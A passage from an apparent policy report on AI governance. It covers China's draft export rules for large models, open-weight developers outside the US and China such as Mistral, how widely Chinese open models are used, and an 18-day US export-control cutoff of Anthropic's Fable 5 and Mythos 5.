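A commerce ministry spokesperson set out how the rules would apply to different ways of taking a model abroad, in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

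| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the rules |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the rules |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it on other computers abroad | Ordinary licence |

Technology already made public through open release or academic papers would be exempt. The spokesperson said companies with automatic licences could in most cases export as soon as they filed the paperwork.

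At least one published model, Kimi K3, clearly meets a test for needing a licence. People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) puts it at 2.8 trillion parameters, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) placed it in the top three of a general index in August. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, would also meet the ranking test on Artificial Analysis's index. DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), so it would need a licence only if it met a test other than the one for size.

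The ranking test depends heavily on which index is used, since a model can be excellent at finding software flaws and ordinary at everything else. The test would also cover more Chinese models if American companies stopped improving theirs, because new Chinese models would pass the American ones in the rankings.

### A valve or a licence to continue

In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that the government is using the draft to make clear that it can stop the release of models, though it isn't doing so for now. Yuyuan Tantian presents the rules as permission to continue releasing them. It reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. Neither company had responded to Reuters when Stan wrote, and Yuyuan Tantian, as a state-run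 account, has an obvious interest in calming foreign customers.

Moonshot's conduct is better evidence for the benign reading. The company published K3.1 Pro, its strongest model, nearly three weeks after the registration duty began, so the new rules did not prevent its release abroad, whatever paperwork they required.

The October draft is also milder than ideas that officials and lawyers discussed earlier in the year. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Companies would only file notice of basic models, the state would assess frontier models before export, and models that affected national security would in principle stay closed. In June and early July, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according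 to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). One option was to stop foreigners from downloading weights while still selling them access, according to a press report summarised in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

Companies may have persuaded the ministries not to do this. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the draft changed over several months and reflected many of the companies' requests. But Chinese developers may not be good judges of how long the policy will last. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* observes that in July the developers' leaders told visitors they felt no official pressure to close their models, while the press was reporting the ministry's talks on restrictions.

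The case for the valve is that officials would have to change little to restrict releases. As Webster says, the government could always have stopped a release by legal or other means. The new system would add a list of what companies are sending abroad and a licence that officials could make harder to get. The ministries wrote the list themselves and promise to keep adjusting it. They also imposed the registration duty on the day they announced it, without waiting for comments.

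The draft could also block open releases through its controls on cyber technology. It would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. General models increasingly do both, as GLM-5.3 showed in August. If officials decided that a new general model contained the banned technology, the automatic licence for open releases would not help, because banned technology cannot be exported at all. The spokesperson said the government wanted to keep such tools away from people who might attack critical infrastructure, and that concern also applies to general models with the same abilities.

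On this evidence, Chinese companies will probably keep publishing strong models for at least the next few releases. Beijing's ability to stop releases becomes more important once a model looks dangerous to China itself. *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) reports that Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, expects Beijing may eventually find frontier models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Chinese officials were already deeply worried in July that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. They would have similar reason to worry about an equally capable Chinese model that anyone could download.

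### Export control without a limit at home

Even if China stopped releasing its strongest weights, that would not make it a party to a tool-only regime. Yuyuan Tantian says the draft rules cover the export of a technology, not the technology itself. A company in Beijing could still train an autonomous general agent with 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times Aguirre's cap, and use it throughout China. It could also sell access to customers abroad, because the draft does not cover API services.

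If China stopped releasing its strongest weights, companies in member states and criminals elsewhere could no longer get the newest ones. Members would still be under pressure to withdraw, and that pressure might increase, because their companies could no longer use the same models as their Chinese competitors.

Beijing might also close its models to guard its best technology from competitors rather than out of restraint. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China, and at the July meetings officials discussed making the theft of AI technology an offence under national security law. Arcesati says it is unclear whether the interest in export controls comes from fear of AI or fear of losing know-how.

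At home, China regulates particular uses of AI closely but places only modest requirements on the underlying models, according to Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Such rules could keep a dangerous model off the market, but only after its developer had trained it.

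### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The US and Chinese governments have so far avoided limits in their talks. When Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, he proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed on the system at the White House later that month. Trump was still reluctant to add new guardrails, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

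On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, planned for Shenzhen the following week, would advance the "superintelligence" dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). None of the announced topics included limits on how much computation developers may use or which weights they may publish.

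The talks give both governments a place to raise such limits. Lu thinks China's leaders have become more willing to discuss the safety of general models as their own models have approached the frontier. She sees AI safety as one of the few subjects on which Chinese and American interests may begin to overlap. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the mistrust between the two countries. That mistrust would matter far more in negotiations over a halt, because each side would have to believe that the other had stopped training.

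### What would show that China is ready to join

The clearest sign would be a Chinese law requiring permission for every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, including runs for models that never leave the country, because it would slow Chinese companies for a reason other than secrecy. Willingness to let outsiders check compliance would be stronger evidence, since Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and then cheat. The export register is no substitute for such a law because it records what companies send abroad, not what they train.

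If Beijing refused to license one powerful open model, the decision would be harder to interpret. If the developer still sold access to the model and trained its successor, the refusal would show only that Beijing wanted to keep the weights private. If officials also stopped the developer from training the successor, they would be acting much as a tool-only regime requires.

The final export list could contain signs that China means to stay out. Automatic licences for open releases would be weak evidence by themselves, since China has no reason to hold back while American companies race ahead. They would be stronger evidence if the ministries kept them after Chinese models had overtaken American ones. The draft also promises automatic licences to Chinese companies that build their own data centres abroad. Generous use of that provision would help these companies train models in third countries,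 which an agreement between the United States and China might not cover.

Washington could learn more by proposing that each government tell the other about every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold the Chinese draft already uses. This would not stop anyone from building anything, and both sides would give up far less than under a halt. A Chinese refusal would therefore be a bad sign for any larger agreement. If China accepted, the two governments would have a list of runs that inspectors could later check.

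## Open-weight developers outside the United States and China

If the United States and China agreed to stop their companies from publishing general models and did so, the French company Mistral could still publish them, because it has already trained a strong general model from scratch on its own chips. South Korea is backing several companies that hope to train such models too. Developers in most other countries either adapt foreign models or train their own at a level well below that of the leading Chinese developers.

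### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights at the end of the month. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The training took roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

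One of these chips performs up to about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, but training never runs at full speed. If the chips averaged between a fifth of the 16-bit speed and half of the 8-bit speed for 60 days, the training used roughly 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is at least ten times MIRI's proposed limit and at most a twentieth of Aguirre's.

Mistral's Large 4 is still far behind on general ability. Artificial Analysis gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 46 on the current version of its index. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a page comparing the French company's models, lists Large 4 at 26. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 33, although it uses only 16 billion parameters at a time, a third as many as Large 4. The 20-point gap between Large 4 and Kimi can't be neatly converted into months, because a point near the top of the index may take longer to gain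 than one near the bottom.

Mistral does much better at programming. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's changes, Mistral reports 19.7% for Large 4, 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 17.3% for Kimi K3. In a blind comparison, human graders preferred Large 4's code to Kimi K3's on 64% of prompts. Mistral chose which results to publish, and it made these comparisons before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro. Even so, a buyer who mainly wants a coding agent might reasonably treat Large 4 as a substitute for a Chinese model.

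Large 4 scores 51% on Artificial Analysis's cyber index, against 41% for Kimi K3 and 36% for GLM-5.3, which did so well in Epoch AI's tests. But the index partly measures willingness to do the tasks. Mistral itself points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on one of its tests because they refuse. Large 4 also refused 97% of plainly malicious requests, the highest rate Mistral measured among open models, though anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

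Mistral has also been improving quickly. Its earlier model, Medium 3.5, scores 5 on the same index. Mistral trained its previous flagship, Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, which together had about a third of the computing power used for Large 4. In the three weeks between the preview and the release of the weights, further training raised Large 4's score on a test of command-line work from 28% to 41%.

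### Developers in other countries

Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview of Large 4 ranked behind models from four Chinese companies, but ahead of every other model from outside the United States and China, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. The other ranked developers from outside those two countries were therefore further from Kimi K3.1 Pro than Mistral was.

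The table lists one open release from each country. All but Mistral's date from around the beginning of 2026 or earlier, and several of the developers have since published newer models. These releases are better evidence of how each developer works than of how good its latest model is.

| Country | Open release | Parameters | How the developer made it | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | 1 trillion | From scratch | Private investors |
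| South Korea | SK Telecom's A.X K1, around January 2026 | 519 billion | From scratch | National programme |
| Russia | Sber's GigaChat 3 Ultra, November 2025 | 702 billion | From scratch, according to Sber | State-controlled bank |
| Israel | AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, July 2025 | 398 billion | From scratch | Private investors |
| Canada | Cohere's Command A, March 2025 | 111 billion | From scratch | Private investors, with federal money for computing |
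| Switzerland | Apertus, September 2025 | 70 billion | From scratch | Public universities and a national supercomputer |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Think, September 2025 | 32 billion | Built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | State-backed university |
| Japan | Llama 3.3 Swallow, March 2025 | 70 billion | Built on Meta's Llama | Public research institutes |
| India | Sarvam-M, May 2025 | 24 billion | Built on Mistral Small | Private; a national programme supports later models |

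South Korea has the most deliberate plan. According to Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts open models for download, the South Korean government picked five companies in mid-2025 to build competitive Korean models: Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research. In January 2026 it dropped two of them, including Naver Cloud, which failed the test of independence because it had reused part of an Alibaba model. Three Korean models were among the most talked-about on Hugging Face that February, though popularity there is a poor guide to ability.

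### Sorting them into three groups

These developers can be sorted by whether they train models from scratch, whether their model scores close to a current Chinese flagship on an independent test, and whether they control enough chips to train a successor.

Mistral is the only open-weight developer outside the United States and China that can be counted as able to train a competitive general model alone. It clearly trains from scratch and has its own data centres. Its models are competitive in programming but not in general ability, so a stricter reader could conclude that no developer in this group qualifies.

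The developers of the Emirati, Japanese and Indian models in the table adapted weights that others had trained, but developers in the Emirates and India have also trained their own. Sarvam, in India, has since trained larger models of its own, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained its 180-billion-parameter Falcon model from scratch in 2023. Neither developer has matched Mistral in Artificial Analysis's ranking, so adaptation remains their more likely route to a competitive general model.

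South Korea, Canada, Switzerland and Israel train their own models but are not near the frontier. Russia probably belongs with them. Sber's model is larger than any other in the table except Mistral's, but size alone is a poor measure of ability, and sanctions make it hard for Russian companies to buy the chips to train a successor. South Korea looks most likely to move closer to the frontier, since it has several experienced companies and a government that wants this.

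These positions partly reflect choice. A Korean or Swiss team could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it further, starting 20 index points above the best model trained from scratch outside the United States and China. National programmes often avoid this because they want a model whose origins they can vouch for. If no better American or Chinese models were coming, some programmes would probably reconsider.

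### What a release ban would do to them

Mistral would gain most. It has led the open-model market before, which *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) shows by counting derivative models on Hugging Face. In January 2024, when two small Mistral models were popular, 58% of new derivatives came from European base models. By February 2026, the European share had fallen to 4% and the Chinese share had reached 70%.

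A ban could reverse this quickly because users of open models soon switch to newer ones. Hugging Face finds that interest in a model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Developers that stop updating their models fall behind those that continue. The published Kimi and Qwen models would still work after a ban, but a company that wanted a newer model would have to get it from a developer in Paris.

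Mistral's gain would depend on what the United States and China had banned. If they stopped publishing weights but continued training, their closed models would keep improving, and Mistral would mainly win customers who insist on holding the weights. If they also stopped training, Mistral could eventually have the strongest model in the world. It would lose some help, including the Chinese papers and models it can now study. An export embargo would also stop it from adding Nvidia chips, but it could keep using those it has.

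Developers who adapt foreign models would lose their supply of new ones. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of new adaptations in February 2026. The old weights would remain available, and further training could improve them for some time. After that, these developers would need a stronger base model, and Mistral, in France, would be the obvious supplier. Including France in the regime would therefore also limit what developers in Abu Dhabi or Tokyo could do. If France stayed out, the regime's members would have to worry about all of these developers.

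The direct effect on countries that train their own weaker models would be small, since they don't depend on American or Chinese weights. Their governments might react more strongly. South Korea, for example, agreed in March 2026 to build a data centre with Reflection AI, an American start-up that was to bring its open models to the country. A ban would end that part of the arrangement and give the government more reason to increase spending on South Korean companies.

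### Sovereignty as a motive

Governments and companies in these countries want AI that a foreign power can't take away. Mistral pitches its models to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The American export controls on Mythos and Fable gave those businesses some reason to worry. Mistral makes the same argument about cybersecurity, where a hospital or bank could lose its main defensive tool halfway through an attack.

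A ministry that runs a model on its own servers can also keep its files within its jurisdiction, which 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) describes as part of what Mistral offers governments. Hugging Face adds that public institutions can adapt an open model to local data under national rules, and that developers often prefer models that represent their own languages. Mistral Large 4's training data covers more than 160 languages, including every official EU language.

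Most of these wants are compatible with a freeze. MIRI's draft would let existing models keep running, so a French ministry could permanently keep a copy of Large 4, or of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on French soil. The draft would also allow 10²³ FLOP of further training. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a developer could train Large 4 on some 340 billion additional tokens, enough for a good deal of work on a national language or legal system.

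A government that wants a national AI industry would find a freeze harder to accept. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, according to 商傳媒, and its investors are paying for future models. Joining would also lock in the current order, in which American companies have the strongest models and France is well behind. A government that supports Mistral because it distrusts foreign control would struggle to defend the American and Chinese inspectors in MIRI's draft.

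The United States and China could make it easier for France and South Korea to join by giving them seats on the council that approves training runs. They could also offer copies of stronger frozen models to run in monitored data centres, which would reduce the disadvantage of starting late. Compensation for investors, or guaranteed chips for scientific and industrial systems, would also help. A promise of access over the internet would be worth little, because the United States and China could withdraw it.

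Mistral has set a modest precedent for inspection. Before publishing Large 4, it let security companies and state authorities test a less restricted version for about three weeks. Officials who have examined a finished model might find it easier to ask to inspect the next one during training. Large 4 probably also reached 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, so Mistral would already have to notify the European Commission of a comparable successor.

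### How many more states the two powers would need

The number of countries a regime needs at the start depends on its compute limit. Running at full capacity, the chips that trained Mistral's Large 4 would take between three and sixteen years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. No developer in the table is known to have come near that cap, so a regime that adopted it could start with the United States and China and deal with the others as they bought more chips. In the meantime, Mistral could publish several better models, subject to any approval the rules required.

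MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would affect far more countries. Mistral's cluster could pass it in less than a week. By the usual formula, Falcon 180B took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 and the Swiss universities' Apertus about 6 × 10²⁴, so the Emirates and Switzerland have already crossed it. To enforce this limit everywhere, a two-power regime would probably need all nine countries in the table.

If the aim is only to prevent competitive general models, the regime currently seems to need two more states, France almost certainly and South Korea probably. A rule for the whole European Union would be safer than a French one because Mistral could place its data centres anywhere in the Union. The case for South Korea rests more on its companies and its government's plans than on any measured result. Canada and the United Arab Emirates come next, but either could prove unimportant or become important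 sooner than expected. Mistral rose from 5 to 26 on the index with a single new model, so a list drawn up this winter could be wrong by next autumn.

Counting national developers also misses states that have chips but no well-known laboratory. Such a state could build on published weights even if it has never released a model. The United States and China would therefore need the cooperation of any state that hosts a cluster the size of Mistral's, which amounts to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

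## How widely Chinese open models are used, and what cutting access does

A regime's members could more easily keep out offshore releases if few of their companies relied on them. By most counts, Chinese open models are now the most widely used in the world. But these counts measure how often people download or run a model, and a company that runs a model every day may still be able to replace it in an afternoon. To measure dependence, a regime needs to know how much users would lose, and for how long, if the supply of new models stopped.

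### Downloads, derivatives and tokens

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. The Chinese total had been 97 million a year earlier, and it passed the American total in late July 2025.

A download here means any request for a model's files. Software that fetches a model every time it runs an automated test can add thousands of downloads without adding a user. The count can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers from its own machines adds only one download. Nobody knows which error is larger. The count also leaves out downloads from other hosting sites, such as ModelScope.

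Hugging Face puts the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41%, whereas Lambert and Brand's totals imply 56%. The figures cover different periods, and Lambert and Brand include only prominent language models, while Hugging Face counts everything on its site, including many models uploaded by individuals.

Derivatives are better evidence that someone has put work into a model. About 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on a Chinese model, and Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Lambert and Brand can count only derivatives whose makers publish them and name the original model, so they miss adaptations that companies keep private.

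A third measure is the number of tokens processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. In January 2026, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the tokens that went to the ten most popular open models, up from 2.8% fourteen months earlier. That figure excludes closed models. OpenRouter's own study, which Quartz describes, covered 100 trillion tokens sent to open and closed models over about a year. Chinese open models averaged about 13% of the weekly total and came close to 30% in some weeks.

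Their share has grown much larger since then. In the week to 22 November 2026, the six Chinese models among OpenRouter's top nine processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

OpenRouter suits developers who shop around, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run models on their own servers. Token counts also favour cheap models, since people who pay little per token have less reason to economise. Chu (2026) reports in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 41 trillion tokens in one October week, nearly a quarter of all OpenRouter traffic.

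Chinese models do less well on other measures. On Vercel, a platform for building web applications, open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. RAND (2026) counted visits to the websites of the major American and Chinese models and found that the American ones dominate. Chinese models have therefore done better among software developers than among people who use chatbots in a browser.

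### How much of this use involves general AI

In Lambert and Brand's count, about three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Across Hugging Face, the median downloaded model has 406 million parameters. Models of that size help with search, tagging and document processing. They are tools under Aguirre's definition, so a tool-only regime would have no reason to restrict them.

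One small Qwen model, with two billion parameters and the ability to read images, had 207 million downloads by May 2026. The ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion parameters had 119 million downloads combined. Eight of those ten were Chinese, so China also leads among the models closest to general AI. But those eight had about 95 million downloads, a small fraction of the Chinese total.

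American open models can compete when developers release them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 38 million downloads by the same date, more than any model in the largest class.

OpenRouter's figures are more relevant to general AI, because its users mostly choose larger models. In its 100-trillion-token study, programming and technology made up 39% of the use of Chinese open models. A coding agent that works for hours on its own is much closer to what a tool-only regime would forbid than a program that sorts receipts is. Still, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model available. A good part of the demand for Chinese models is for something cheap and adequate, which a member state could meet with permitted tools.

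A single copy of a model can be enough for misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a series of breaches at large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Halving the number of legitimate users would not have prevented these breaches.

### What congressional investigators found in three companies

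The committee's report on Chinese models, which it published jointly with the House Select Committee on China on 20 November 2026, gives the best view so far of use that the public counts miss. The seven-month investigation began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, and the committees added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed staff. The committees also read internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, and met federal agencies, researchers and AI developers.

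Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include their use. Airbnb's assistant could also run for years on a single recorded download without adding to OpenRouter's totals.

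Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on a base model from Moonshot AI. Customers had no easy way to know this, and the public learned it only after an independent developer identified the base model. The Lowy Institute points out that most customers would never notice, since they open the application and write code.

DoorDash uses Chinese models widely but appears to depend heavily on only a few of them. It had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 each to run. It told investigators that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

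The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). These examples cannot show how common the use of Chinese models is, because the committees sought out companies that used them. Their letter to DoorDash, for example, cited a post in which a founder described the company's use of Chinese models. The report also cites Hugging Face's 41% figure as evidence of wide use in the American economy, but that figure covers downloads worldwide.

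The two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are Republicans who see Chinese AI as a threat. The press release from the House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China in its title of trying to get American companies "addicted". The foreword compares Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Chinese experts cited in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, called the inquiry politically driven. The details about the three companies came from the companies themselves, so the chairmen's politics give little reason to doubt them, but the chairmen's account of what Beijing intends deserves more caution.

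The chairmen don't support a tool-only regime either. They want Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure, and a national effort to build American open-weight replacements. If that effort succeeded, American companies would depend less on China, but the world would have more capable open models.

Some companies disclose their Chinese base models without pressure from investigators. Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company, announced in August that it had built its Thomson-1 model on a system adapted from Qwen, according to Fortune (2026). Thomson-1 takes over document-review tasks that Anthropic's Claude used to do. Harvey, an American legal technology company backed by OpenAI, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. National projects, such as the Emirati K2 Think, have done the same.

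Companies usually choose Chinese open models because they cost less, though that is not the only reason. Fortune (2026) reported in July that DoorDash's chief technology officer, Andy Fang, called a Moonshot model both cheaper and "better quality". Joel Hron, chief technology officer at Thomson Reuters, said companies could get useful results by specialising a strong open model and did not need ever larger ones. Tool AI can review documents and summarise calls. Composer 2 is harder to classify because it is a coding agent, and losing general models would affect its users more.

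### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The closest thing to an experiment on cutting access came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could give any foreigner access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. According to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, officials were worried that users could get round the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for finding software vulnerabilities.

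Anthropic disagreed with the order but switched both models off for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown the next day. The department withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and access began to return on 1 July, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

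Many people expected Chinese developers to gain. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that businesses around the world were reconsidering their reliance on American models. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 a day after the cut-off, and its founder advertised the model's openness and called the restrictions "deeply regrettable". Zhipu's shares rose, but share prices reflect what investors expect, and usage figures are a better guide to what customers did.

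The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily adds up the figures on OpenRouter's leaderboard every week. The June figures come from four of its articles, all by 宋 (2026): *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑*, *18.42万亿Token！中国AI大模型周调用量连续七周领跑*, *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑*, and *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%*.

| Week in June 2026 | All tokens on OpenRouter (trillions) | Chinese models on the leaderboard | American models on the leaderboard |
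|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7, before the order | 36.1 | 14.19 | 3.20 |
| 8–14, the order comes on the 12th | 44.6 | 18.42 | 5.72 |
| 15–21, first full week without Fable 5 | 46.7 | 18.81 | 5.76 |
| 22–28, second full week | 46.7 | 20.39 | 4.25 |

Use of Chinese models grew fastest in the week of the order, by 30%, but Anthropic did not switch Fable 5 off until that Friday. In the first full week without it, use of Chinese models rose by only 2%, more slowly than use of the platform as a whole. Use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not affect, rose by 36%, the largest percentage increase the newspaper reported. Use of DeepSeek-V4-Flash grew by 12% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 by 10%, while use of leading models from MiniMax and Tencent fell by 13% and 12%.

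In the second full week, Chinese use rose 8% and American use fell 26%, which looks more like a shift to China, but much of the change comes from how the newspaper counts. It includes only models on the leaderboard, and that week GLM-5.2 joined the list while Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped off. GLM-5.2 added 2.11 trillion tokens, more than the whole increase in the Chinese total. Sonnet had been in ninth place, just behind Opus 4.8, which had 1.69 trillion, so its departure could explain most or all of the 1.51 trillion drop in the American total.

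The leaderboard also omits most use of American models. 宋 cites the research group Exponential View, which found that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together received 33% of OpenRouter's tokens in June, down from 72% a year earlier. A third of 46.7 trillion tokens is about 15 trillion, roughly three times the leaderboard's total for American models. Former Fable 5 customers could have moved to an American model outside the top nine without their use appearing in the table.

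The best remaining sign of displacement is that use of GLM-5.2 rose by 66% in that second week, but new models often grow that fast even without a cut-off. MiniMax M3, another new Chinese model, grew by 73% in its second week on the leaderboard, which was mostly before the cut-off.

The longer record shows no turning point either. Chinese models had led the leaderboard since the beginning of May, six weeks before the order. In mid-July, after Fable 5 had returned, they held all top five places. The American share had been falling for a year, and a few weeks without one model did not visibly change that trend. Some customers may well have switched because of the order, but too few to stand out in these data.

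### What the episode can show about a tool-only regime

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic switched it off. Hardly anyone could have built a product around it by then, so few customers had much to replace. They could also use other American models in the meantime, although the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A tool-only regime, by contrast, would for years stop every leading developer in the member states from producing a successor.

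The worldwide shutdown also left researchers without a comparison group. Everyone lost access on the same day, so nobody can separate the order's effect on the use of Chinese models from the effects of GLM-5.2's release or the general growth in AI use. If Anthropic had cut off only foreigners, researchers could have compared them with American customers. A larger move to Chinese models among the foreigners would then have been good evidence of displacement.

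The episode does show how much control a government has over a closed model. One letter to one company cut off Fable 5 users in every country within a day. A tool-only regime could use the same power against its members' own services, but not against published weights like GLM-5.2's.

A freeze like MIRI's would not cause a sudden loss of this kind, since existing models would keep running. Customers would switch only if foreign models became clearly better or cheaper than the frozen ones. Lambert and Brand's OpenRouter data are better evidence for this kind of switching. Meta had 37.4% of open-model tokens in January 2025, then fell behind its competitors and was out of the monthly top ten by August. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% to 31.1% between June 2025 and January 2026. Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the tokens by January.

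If developers behaved the same way during a freeze, many would abandon the frozen American models within months of a better foreign release, unless the law stopped them. But changing models on OpenRouter takes very little effort, and a bank that had tested and approved one model for its own systems would move more slowly.

Fast switching also means that few of these developers depend on any particular Chinese company, though they do need someone to supply a cheap and capable open model. Alternatives are limited at present, since the House report found that the best American open model ranked tenth on an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. If Beijing used its proposed export rules to stop new releases, companies like Airbnb would lose only future improvements, and how much that mattered would depend on whether anyone else was still making better models.

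### Data that would measure dependence

Officials would first need to know which models companies use in their products. The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in each product and where they came from. With such a list, a regulator could have counted Composer 2 as use of a Chinese model without waiting for an outsider to discover it. Cloud companies could also report how many tokens each model processes on their machines. For companies with their own servers, a survey would need a random sample, because three companies chosen for their use of Chinese models can't show how common that use is across the economy.

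Replacement trials would show how much the use of Chinese open models matters. A company would run a week of real work on the best model the regime allows, then record the extra cost, the additional mistakes and the time its engineers spent switching. DoorDash's six months is an estimate, and a trial could show that the true figure is three weeks or a year.

The trials should also record which tasks need a general agent. If a permitted tool could answer Airbnb's guests as well as Qwen does, Airbnb would have little reason to lobby against the regime, even with 80,000 exchanges a day. A software company that runs far fewer requests through a Chinese coding agent would press its government to leave the regime if every permitted substitute doubled the time its projects take.

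## How much compute, talent and chip supply a regime must cover

Before anyone can download an open-weight model, someone has to train it, which takes chips, people who know how to use them, and factories that make more chips. A regime's coverage of existing compute is the share of the world's AI chips on which its members could detect and stop a forbidden training run. Its coverage of talent is the share of researchers able to improve general AI whose work it restricts. Its coverage of chip supply is the share of new production that its members could withhold from an outsider.

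These shares help predict who would win a race, or how much an outsider would be held back without the members' chips, but they are a poor guide to danger. The danger depends on how many chips the largest holdout has and what it could train with them, because the computation a training run needs doesn't grow when the rest of the world buys more chips.

### From chips to days

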